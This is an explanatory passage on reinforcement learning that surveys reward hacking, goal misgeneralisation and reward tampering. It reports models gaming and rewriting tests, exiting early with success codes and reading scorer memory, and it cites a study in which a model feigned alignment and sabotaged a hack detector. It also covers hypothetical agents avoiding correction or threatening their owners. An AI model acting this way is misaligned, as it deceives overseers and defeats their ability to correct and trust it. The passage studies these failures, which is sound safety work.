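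The trained policy improved only slightly on the alternatives, averaging 51.90 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.22 for GRPO and 50.39 for PPO with an ordinary pretrained critic. Each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as an iteration of standard PPO.

Wang and colleagues changed the form of the critic's estimate instead. When the value is a probability of success, each new token updates it by Bayes' rule:

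$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the chance rises to 67%. The critic therefore outputs one number per token and adds these numbers up, instead of estimating each value from scratch.

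A method with a new critic raised average mathematics scores over PPO by 7.0 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 8.4 points for one with 8 billion. In a separate test with a fixed policy, the new critic got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. It isn't obvious how such a small improvement could produce such a large gain, but part of the gain may come from other differences between the methods, such as the loss used to train the critic.

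None of this work makes the reward itself more accurate. If a program can pass by ending the tests early, a perfect critic will assign a value close to 1 to the line of code that ends them.

### How a test suite becomes a flawed reward

Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests check only 2, 3, 4, 9 and 11. A function that returns "prime" for 2, 3 and 11 and "not prime" for everything else passes all five tests. The model gets the same reward as it would for a correct function, although this one is wrong about 5, 7 and every prime above 11.

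Running more tests helps catch accidental errors. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing 10 random tests, but a 0.6% chance of passing 100. More tests don't help against a program that copies the expected answers from a test file it can read. Hiding the tests prevents copying, but the program may still be able to interfere with the software that runs them.

DeepSeek's developers collected 7,655 competition problems whose original tests were not public, and had a language model write programs that generated new tests. They removed any test that correct solutions failed, then kept tests that caught known incorrect solutions. This is a sensible way to find ordinary bugs, but the incorrect solutions came from people who were presumably trying to solve the problem, so the tests might not catch a program written to defeat them.

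A rule that checks only the result also gives a lucky guess the same score as good reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules as a form of compression, in which many different behaviours get the same score. A model may guess the answer and make up the working, or rewrite the tests if it has access to them.

Group-relative training can strengthen an exploit quickly. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 1% of its attempts at problems it can't otherwise solve. With 16 attempts per problem, about 15% of groups will contain at least one successful exploit. If the exploit is the only pass in its group, its advantage is +3.87. On a problem where 13 other attempts pass honestly, its advantage is only +0.38. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on the hardest problems, because honest attempts rarely pass there.

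Once cheating is common, training may also stop correcting it. If four of eight attempts solve the problem and the other four cheat successfully, all eight get the same reward. Their advantages are then 0, so the update does not reinforce the honest attempts over the cheating ones.

### Cheating that training rewarded

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of OpenAI's reasoning models exploited its reward during training. The model had to write code that passed a set of unit tests, and it found two exploits that worked across many of these tasks. One ended the program early with a code that signals success, before all the tests had run. The other raised an exception that made the testing software skip the tests. In other cases, where the tests were weak, the model wrote placeholder functions,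 such as a verification function that always returned "true".

These exploits earned reward during training, so the updates made them more likely. Because the researchers had not set out to teach them, the case is good evidence that ordinary training on tests can produce cheating, although it doesn't show how often this happens in other training runs.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained two copies of each of three language models on programming problems with ten tests each. The control copy earned a reward only if its program passed all ten tests, while the other copy earned one only if its program passed at least one test and failed at least one. Both copies received the same problems and instructions, so any systematic difference between them came from the reward.

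| Task | What the flawed reward paid for | Hack rate, correct reward | Hack rate, flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Passing some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |
| Writing within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Judging equally good responses | Preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude | 0% | 93–100% |

The models largely learned to do what was rewarded, even when it contradicted the instructions. But the programming task was more extreme than a normal flawed test suite, because correct solutions received no reward, whereas real tests usually reward correct solutions as well as exploits. The high rates of cheating therefore don't measure how often models would discover exploits on their own.

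Yan and Hewitt count any program that passes some tests and fails others as a hack, including honest attempts with bugs. The 11–15% in the programming controls is therefore probably mostly ordinary failure. To identify deliberate cheating, researchers have to look at how a program passed, not only at its score.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help to reveal cheating, but some models cheat without mentioning it there.

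### Cheating in evaluations

A model can also cheat after training, when a tester or a user gives it a task. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) points out that cheating during training and cheating afterwards both involve a gap between what someone specified and what they meant. A high score during training changes the model's parameters and makes the behaviour more likely, whereas a tester running an evaluation usually just records the score.

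METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported many such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). It gave OpenAI's o3 and other models programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which that program had already calculated, and returned it. In other runs, models altered the timer or the code that measured their performance.

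METR found cheating by o3 in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that models could see the complete scoring program in RE-Bench. The combined rate of about 4% mostly reflects how many runs METR did on each set.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the cheating. When METR asked o3 whether such a strategy matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no in all ten trials. Telling the model not to cheat also had little effect on one of the tasks where it cheated most.

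These results don't show what caused the behaviour. Earlier training may have rewarded similar exploits, which would fit what Baker and colleagues saw. The model may also have learned about such exploits from human-written text, or treated an instruction to get the highest score as permission to use any method. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare models with different training, as Yan and Hewitt did.

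Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post, METR said its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating, and that it did not consider the figures robust.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the time horizon is below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above eight hours. Leaving out the three attempts with cheating gives 4 out of 7, or 57%, which also puts the horizon above eight hours. But leaving them out assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded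 about as often on those attempts as on the other seven, and it may have cheated because it couldn't solve them.

Newer collections contain far more examples of cheating but don't show how common it is. Terminal-Wrench, the benchmark that Belenky and colleagues used to test a lightweight detector, has 3,632 runs in which an agent cheated and received the reward. Its creators had prompted the agents to look for exploits, so the number doesn't measure how often agents cheat without being told to. Researchers could use the collection to train and compare detectors, then run them on unprompted work.

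An agent's interest in the scoring system can have effects well outside the test. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, METR concluded in an August report that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Does learning to cheat affect other behaviour?

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested at Anthropic whether a model that cheats on programming tests is also worse in other respects. They gave a pretrained model additional documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to these methods.

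The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on separate tests of misalignment, although the researchers had not rewarded any of the behaviour those tests measured. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on the code for their research project, which included a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

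After further training with human feedback on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation could have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers could reduce the wider misalignment by preventing the cheating, making the later safety training more varied, or adding an instruction during training that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting. With this last method, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75–90% lower.

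In this last result the model kept using the exploits, so the wider misalignment probably did not come simply from practising them. It seems to depend on what cheating meant in context. Cheating against the user's wishes may strengthen a general tendency to act against those wishes, which cheating with permission need not do. Wang, Tian and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which a model learns to treat whatever evaluates it as separate from the task, and then does the same in other settings.

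The experiment shows that learning to cheat can have these effects, but not how often it does in normal training. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and taught the model about exploits beforehand, which made it much easier for the model to discover how to cheat. Inoculation prompting doesn't fix the flaws in the reward function. A model trained this way may be safer in other situations, but it has still had little practice at writing working code for tasks whose tests can be fooled.

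## Does a trained agent pursue the reward or something that went with it?

The reward program only has to run during training. If an engineer removed the sensor that counts dust for the vacuum cleaner's reward after training, the robot would drive the same routes as before, because it chooses its actions from its learned policy or value estimates. In an unfamiliar flat, its behaviour depends on whether the policy or estimates respond to dust or to something that happened to accompany dust in the training flats, such as carpet.

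The convergence theorems for tables don't settle this question, because they cover only states that the agent visits repeatedly. If a planning agent considers an action it never tried in training, its value estimate for the result is a guess based on resemblance to earlier states.

### When the training data fit several goals

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching a coin, and during training the coin is always at the end of the level. The agent estimates the value of arriving at a place as a weighted sum of two features. The first is 1 where there is a coin and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 at the end of the level and 0 elsewhere. The two features are always equal during training, so any two weights that add up to 10 give correct estimates. After training, the designer moves the coin to the middle of the level, and the agent has to choose where to go.

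| Weight on coin | Weight on end | Estimate in training | Estimate for coin alone | Estimate for end alone | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Coin |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 | End |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | End |

All four rows have a TD error of 0 on the training data, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. This is consistent with Wang and Zhang's theorem on overlapping features, under which linear TD learning approaches a set of weight vectors that all give the training states the same values but can give different values to states where the features separate.

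The reward doesn't determine which row the agent ends up in. If both weights start at 0, every update raises them equally and they settle at 5 and 5. But if the feature for the end of the level is 2 instead of 1, perhaps because a tall wall there takes up more of the screen than a small coin, its weight grows twice as fast as the coin's. The weights then settle at 2 for the coin and 4 for the end, so the end alone is worth 4 × 2 = 8 and the coin alone 2, as in the third row.

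An agent that skilfully runs to the end and ignores the coin shows goal misgeneralisation, which means that in new situations it competently pursues something that only coincided with reward during training. The reward function is exactly what the designer wanted, but the agent scores poorly on it, whereas an agent that games its specification scores highly.

### The CoinRun experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning of agents pursuing something that went with the reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained an actor-critic agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated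 levels, all with the coin against a wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The agent often collects the coin anyway because it is in the agent's path. When the paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it had partly learned to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

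Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is surprising, because an agent that ran to the end of those levels and got the coin by accident 55.5% of the time would lose only about 0.9% of the total reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

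A little variety in training doesn't always teach an agent to pursue the reward itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. When they trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

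Two other experiments show different kinds of substitute goal:

- **Colour instead of shape.** The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It isn't obvious that this was wrong, because the training task had never required a choice between colour and shape.
- **Means instead of ends.** An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, and sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory.

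### The actor and the critic can learn different goals

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic and found that it had learned to value the end of the level, where the coin had been during training. Its value estimates were much higher there than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

The actor had learned something different again. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent kept moving right, through the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. This is probably because moving right had always been the way to increase the critic's estimate during training, and the agent had never needed to stop or turn back.

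Correcting the critic after training would not have changed the behaviour, because a trained actor chooses actions without using it. An agent that plans with its value estimates would be more likely to stop at the wall, though it would still ignore the coin.

To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, the researchers compared the explanation that an agent was heading for some location with the alternative that it was following an arbitrary rule for reacting to what was in front of it. On a 20 × 20 grid, a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. In CoinRun, they used changes such as the permeable wall to test one suspected goal at a time.

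### Training on the levels where goals separate

More recently, researchers have tried to find the informative levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels, with training that minimises regret. Regret is the best possible expected return in a level minus the policy's expected return.

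Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best average return, it may produce this mouse. The first theorem in the paper shows that a policy that pursues the substitute goal can count as nearly optimal whenever the levels that distinguish the two goals are rare enough. It doesn't show that training will produce that policy.

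Minimax regret training adds an adversary that chooses levels where the agent's regret is high. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, which could raise the mouse's regret from 0.01 to close to 1. The second theorem covers agents that can observe the whole level. If such an agent's policy is within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of those levels.

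The researchers tested both approaches in three grid environments and varied the share of levels in which the goals separated.

| Environment | Substitute goal | Share needed with a fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% |

In the corner environment, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most advanced version could edit levels to create similar ones, and it used the exact best return for each level. It was robust in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

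Developers can't usually calculate the best possible return in a level. When the same method estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved in that level, the method did worse than the fixed mixture on keys and chests. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret there was too low and the adversary passed over the levels that mattered.

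Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels. A level where the agent has missed a loophole in the written reward has high regret, just like one where it has missed the cheese. An adversary that finds such a level will train the agent to exploit the loophole.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that we should not generally expect agents to pursue reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. He thinks training is unlikely to make reward an agent's main goal.

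In the learning algorithm, reward makes the action just taken more or less likely in similar situations. When a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network has been processing the rubbish, the bin and the position of its arm, so the update strengthens those computations. According to Turner, a robot would most directly become a reward optimiser if it already chose actions because it expected reward, since training could then strengthen that tendency.

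One objection is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies the reward. For example, if the goal is the only source of reward and the only red thing, training favours agents that head for red things as strongly as agents that want the reward. This is the same ambiguity as in the table of weights. He also points to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness without making fitness their aim.

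Another objection is that convergence theorems guarantee that the agent will learn an optimal policy for the reward function. Turner replies that an agent in the real world can't meet the theorems' conditions, because trying every action would soon destroy it. If the agent never explores some way of getting reward, its value estimates for the states it does visit may not reflect that reward. In 2023 he added a note that the argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which learn a policy without a model of the environment.

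His description of how reward works in these algorithms seems right, and CoinRun is a clear case of an agent learning to pursue something else. But whether reward becomes the main goal also depends on what the agent can observe and how varied its training is, so the update rule alone is not enough to predict that it won't.

### Replies to Turner

In the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the questioner notes that the writer gwern had disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One reply suggests this could happen if a simple policy-gradient method trained a network containing a more sophisticated decision procedure, which models its environment and chooses actions to get reward.

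For example, an agent might face two levers, one of which pays out half the time and the other never, and someone occasionally swaps them. Suppose the agent has been pulling the paying lever, and there was a 1 in 33 chance of a swap just before its last five pulls. If all five fail, that chance rises to one half, because five failures are 32 times as likely after a swap. A network that has learned to change levers after about five failures behaves as if it were calculating the odds and maximising reward, although the algorithm that trained it contains no such calculation.

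This shows that a simple training algorithm can produce an agent that seeks reward. The agent learns to do so because it sees whether each pull gave a reward and needs that information to choose well. The CoinRun agent had much less reason to learn to seek reward, since the only reward in each episode came at the end.

Turner raises the possibility that varied training also makes reward a more likely goal. If an agent trains on mazes, poems and arithmetic, what it learns about walls helps only in the mazes, but a tendency to work out what earns reward could help in every task. In CoinRun, moving the coin around during training made the coin a better guide to reward than the end of the level. If developers vary everything except the presence of a score, the score may become the best guide. Variety would then make the agent less likely to pursue something that merely went with the reward, but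 more likely to follow the score even where the score is wrong.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's two claims but restates them more narrowly. As its title suggests, the people who build agents aim for reward, so they are likely to notice and change the setup if an agent's substitute goal lowers its reward during training. They have no such reason to remove a substitute goal that lowers reward only after deployment.

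### Does cheating by language models settle it?

Language models can read about how people will score their work, so they could pursue a score in a way that the CoinRun agent could not. In a later post, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argues that the cheating researchers have observed, such as that on the programming tests described earlier, is basically specification gaming. A model that ends the tests early may be repeating a method that training reinforced, rather than choosing it to get reward. He adds that the only experiments on whether models choose actions because those actions maximise reward are ones in which the models could tamper with the reward.

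A comment on the same post suggests an intermediate possibility, that OpenAI's o3 may want to "solve the task", with "the task" meaning something closer to what the reward measures than to what people intend. Such a model would interfere with test code but not necessarily seek reward in other settings. The commenter thinks the risks could still resemble those of a model that wanted reward itself.

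In METR's evaluations, o3 cheated to get a better score even in tests that were not part of its training. It may have been pursuing a high score from a scoring program, which went with reward in training. It may also have assumed that it was still in training. The cheating alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motivations like reward-seeking, but argues that researchers should also consider similar motivations. A reward is easy to distinguish from what accompanies it when the two are a coin and a wall, but much harder to distinguish from a test result or a grader's approval, because all three nearly always coincide during a language model's training.

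### Byrnes on too little and too much fitting

*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) treats the two failures as opposite ends of one process. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI that would plan with a learned value function, as he thinks the human brain does. Temporal-difference learning gradually moves the value function towards the reward, a process he calls "sculpting".

If reward updates sculpt an agent's desires too little, the agent keeps goals it picked up by accident, such as running to the right. If they sculpt its desires too much, its values match the written reward so closely that it exploits mistakes in the reward, like the boat in CoastRunners. Stopping the updates early might prevent the second failure, but in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* Byrnes presents this as a dilemma he can't resolve.

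The vacuum cleaner shows why it is hard to choose when to stop training. Suppose it has learned that sweeping a dirty kitchen is worth 5, but has never emptied its bin onto the floor. After sweeping, its estimates for returning to the dock and for emptying the bin are both 0. Then it empties the bin once by chance. The target for that action is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.45. Emptying the bin now has a higher estimate than returning to the dock, and further learning will raise it towards 23.7.

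Stopping the updates before that accident would have preserved the good behaviour. But if the robot had learned to look for carpet instead of dust, stopping would have preserved that mistake too. The robot might need more training to correct one error and less to avoid the other, so there may be no good time to stop all of its learning.

Another chapter by Byrnes, *The technical alignment problem*, explains why planning makes accidental goals more important. Many value functions agree with the rewards an agent has received but assign different values to plans it has never tried. An inventive agent will consider many such plans, and its value function is most likely to be wrong about them. Unlike the numerical errors of neural networks, these errors can occur even when the estimates are exact for every familiar state. The reward can correct a bad estimate only after the agent has carried out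 the plan, which is too late if the damage is permanent.

Byrnes's account explains CoinRun and CoastRunners well, but "too little" and "too much" are not simply amounts of training. The CoinRun agent trained for 200 million steps, and it needed different levels, because more training on the same ones would have done little to make it prefer the coin. An agent can also have both problems at once if it exploits a reward mistake in familiar states and follows an accidental goal elsewhere.

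### Do people who avoid addictive drugs show goal misgeneralisation?

Byrnes thinks the clearest examples of goal misgeneralisation come from people. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. In his interpretation, the brain's reward function would score taking the drug as good, but the learned value function scores it as bad, and the value function determines what they do.

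The example seems weaker than he suggests, because a drug can give a high immediate reward and still have a low value. Suppose it gives a reward of 10 at once, followed by −0.2 on every later step from ill health and lost friendships. With γ = 0.99, the discounted losses come to 19.8, so taking the drug has a value of −9.8. An agent with accurate value estimates would avoid it without its goals having misgeneralised. With γ = 0.9, the losses come to 1.8, and the same agent would take the drug.

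The example would show goal misgeneralisation only if the person avoided the drug even though taking it would increase their total discounted reward. Nobody can check this, because nobody can read the reward function or discount factor of a human brain. The example does support the more modest point that someone who has never taken the drug must be acting on a learned prediction, perhaps based on other people's warnings, because they have never received the drug's reward.

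Byrnes also mentions people who take disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, or naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. He compares this to an agent editing its own reward function. Taking these drugs is harder to explain as accurate long-term planning. An agent with a constant discount factor that always acted on accurate estimates would not drink, so it wouldn't need disulfiram. People who take it expect to act against their present judgement later. This suggests that more than one process controls their behaviour, rather like the actor that ran through the wall past the point its critic valued most. But it doesn't show which process is closer to the brain's reward.

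### Observations that would favour each view

Researchers can tell which goal an agent pursues only when the possible goals lead to different behavior, as they did when the coin moved. The table compares an agent that has learned a substitute for the reward with one that seeks reward.

| Change after training | Agent with a substitute goal | Agent that seeks reward |
|---|---|---|
| The designer moves the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin |
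| The agent learns that a different behaviour now earns the reward | Carries on as before | Switches to the new behaviour |
| The agent can either do the task or get the reward, but not both | May do the task | Takes the reward |

Turner's prediction would gain support if capable agents that understood their reward kept their old goals in the second and third tests, especially after varied training, and lose support if they switched goals whenever they learned of a new scoring rule. The CoinRun agent provides little evidence either way because it had no way to learn about a new rule.

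Byrnes's account also implies that copies of an agent saved early in training should have more accidental goals, and copies saved later should exploit more of the reward's mistakes, provided that training kept exposing the differences between the agent's goals and the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found weak evidence for the first part of this prediction. In the dish environment, much longer training made agents slightly less likely to misgeneralise. A substitute goal that persisted through long training on levels where it clearly lost reward would be evidence against Byrnes's account.

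Researchers can test whether a language model pursues reward by changing what it believes is rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research developed such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In a simple version, one copy of a model could learn from documents that graders reward short answers, while another copy learned that they reward long ones. If the copies then wrote answers of different lengths without being asked to, their beliefs about reward would have affected their behaviour. Researchers would still have to rule out that the copies were just trying to please the user, for example by telling both that the user wanted medium-length answers.

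## Would a capable agent interfere with its own reward?

An agent can get more reward by doing its task better, or by changing the process that computes or delivers the reward. Changing the process is called reward tampering, or wireheading. The 'wireheading' name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains, even when they needed food and sleep.

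A robot vacuum cleaner that empties its bin and sweeps up the same dust again is gaming its reward without tampering with it, because the sensor counts the dust correctly and the program awards the points as written. The robot would be tampering if it edited the program to award more points, covered the sensor with a dusty film, or stopped its owner from correcting the program.

### The program, its inputs and the people behind it

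*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. It counts interference with people's feedback and corrections as part of the first kind, but treating this interference separately is useful because the defences differ.

| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| The reward program or its output | A system administration agent finds the variable that stores its reward and raises it |
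| The program's inputs | A surveillance agent rewarded for low crime blacks out its own cameras |
| The people who supply or correct the reward | A household robot threatens to break its owner's vinyl records unless it gets full marks |

The examples in the table are hypothetical cases from Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), which classifies tampering by the source of the reward: a program written in advance, a person, or a model that keeps learning from people. An agent with a hard-coded reward can corrupt the reward signal, the program or the observations. No person is involved while the agent runs, so corrupting the observations matters only if someone can step in to correct the program.

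Whether an agent's behaviour counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. A robot that turns its camera changes the inputs to its reward program, but designers normally expect a robot to look around. Everitt and colleagues count a change to the inputs as tampering only if it moves the relationship between the observations and the world outside the range the designers intended. A standard Markov decision process doesn't specify that range, so its states and rewards alone aren't enough to determine whether an agent has tampered.

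### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau introduced a thought experiment about an agent that can tamper with its inputs. The agent's observations pass through a "delusion box", which runs any program the agent chooses. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with another.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, each with access to a box that can alter its observations. The agent that maximises reward receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The agent that tries to reach a goal fabricates observations showing that it has succeeded, if that is quicker than reaching the goal. The agent that tries to predict its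 observations replaces them with an easily predictable sequence. Only the agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

The reward-maximising agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it expects an average reward of *r* without the box and believes with probability *p* that the box works. Ring and Orseau show that it will use the box once

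$$p > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If an agent earns 0.5 per step without interfering with its reward, its confidence threshold for interfering is about 67%. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. An agent that earns more therefore needs more confidence before it interferes, but even one that earns almost the maximum will interfere if it is sure enough.

In a second version, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. An agent that has set its reward to 1 can then lose reward only if its code is changed so that it no longer does this. Ring and Orseau conclude that, in a simplified case, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code. They present most of these results as arguments rather than theorems, and the agents are too powerful for anyone to build.

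### Judging the future by today's reward function

An agent that maximises reward doesn't necessarily have a reason to rewrite its reward program. It depends on which program the agent uses to score the futures it considers. Let *R*<sub>t</sub> be the reward program in place at time *t*, and suppose the agent is planning at time *k*. Leaving out discounting, it could maximise either of two sums:

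$$\text{future reward signals: } \sum_{t>k} R_t(s_t) \qquad\quad \text{current reward function: } \sum_{t>k} R_k(s_t)$$

The first sum scores each future state with the reward program running when that state is reached, while the second scores all of them with today's program. Everitt and colleagues call the second method current-reward-function optimisation and credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for agents that can change their own code.

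Suppose the vacuum cleaner can spend one step rewriting its reward program to give 100 points on every later step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises future reward signals values this at 900, compared with 26.3 for repeatedly emptying its bin and sweeping up the dust. An agent that evaluates future steps with its current program counts only grams of dust, however many points the new program would give. Rewriting collects no dust and delays everything else by a step, so it is worth at most 0.9 × 26.3, or 23.7, and the robot does not rewrite its program.

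Everitt and colleagues reach this result with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to change something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is maximising. For an ordinary agent, one such chain goes from an action to the future reward program and then directly to future reward. Scoring the future with the current program removes the arrow from the future program to reward. The agent's action can't change the current program, because that program is already fixed when the agent acts.

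A change to the future program still matters indirectly, because it changes how the agent will behave later and therefore how many points that behavior would earn under today's program. Suppose the owner plans to add a penalty for emptying the bin. If the robot expects this correction to make it sweep the kitchen once and stop, it values the corrected future at 5 and the uncorrected one at 26.3, so it has a reason to avoid its owner.

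One way to remove this incentive is to have the agent plan as if it will always follow its current program, even though it won't. The robot then values both futures at 26.3 and has no reason to avoid or seek the correction. Everitt and colleagues compare the designs on a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial program rewards rocks. The agent can have this corrected by visiting a user, or change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles.

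| What the agent maximises | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Future reward signals | Sets both rewards to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, expecting its behaviour to change | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring that its behaviour will change | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second agent doesn't tamper with its program in the usual sense, but it still thwarts its designers by protecting a reward function they got wrong. The third can be corrected, but it does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidents or hackers. According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier work suggests that some versions of Sarsa may resemble the second agent and that Q-learning may resemble the third. Q-learning updates its value estimates as if the agent will take the best action next, even if something else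 will determine what the agent does.

### What current-reward optimisation leaves unsolved

The method depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the program, the agent may have an incentive to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Another assumption is that the program scores states of the world, not its own contents.

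An agent also needs to predict future states separately from their rewards, so that it can apply today's program to those states. A planning agent with a model of its environment can do this, but an ordinary Q-learning agent can't, because it learns one number for each action in each state that combines what will happen with how much reward will follow. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter called it an open question how to design an agent that applies today's program to future states without such a model.

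An agent can still tamper with its inputs. A robot that judges future outcomes by its current dust-counting program can stick a film over the sensor, because that program would count the film as dust. Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that knows about the film would then believe the floor is still dirty and get no reward for covering the sensor.

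This works only if the reward program can interpret those beliefs. The same numbers inside a network might mean "probably clean" before an update and "probably dirty" after it. The agent's model of the world also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair point about large errors, but an agent could tell a pistol from a hair dryer and still misjudge whether it has finished a complicated task.

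Correcting the agent may also not be enough if it has built other agents to help it, because, as Everitt and Hutter point out, the helpers could go on pursuing the old reward. None of these methods improves a badly written reward, so the vacuum cleaner will still empty its bin for 26.3 points even if it leaves its program and sensor alone.

### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

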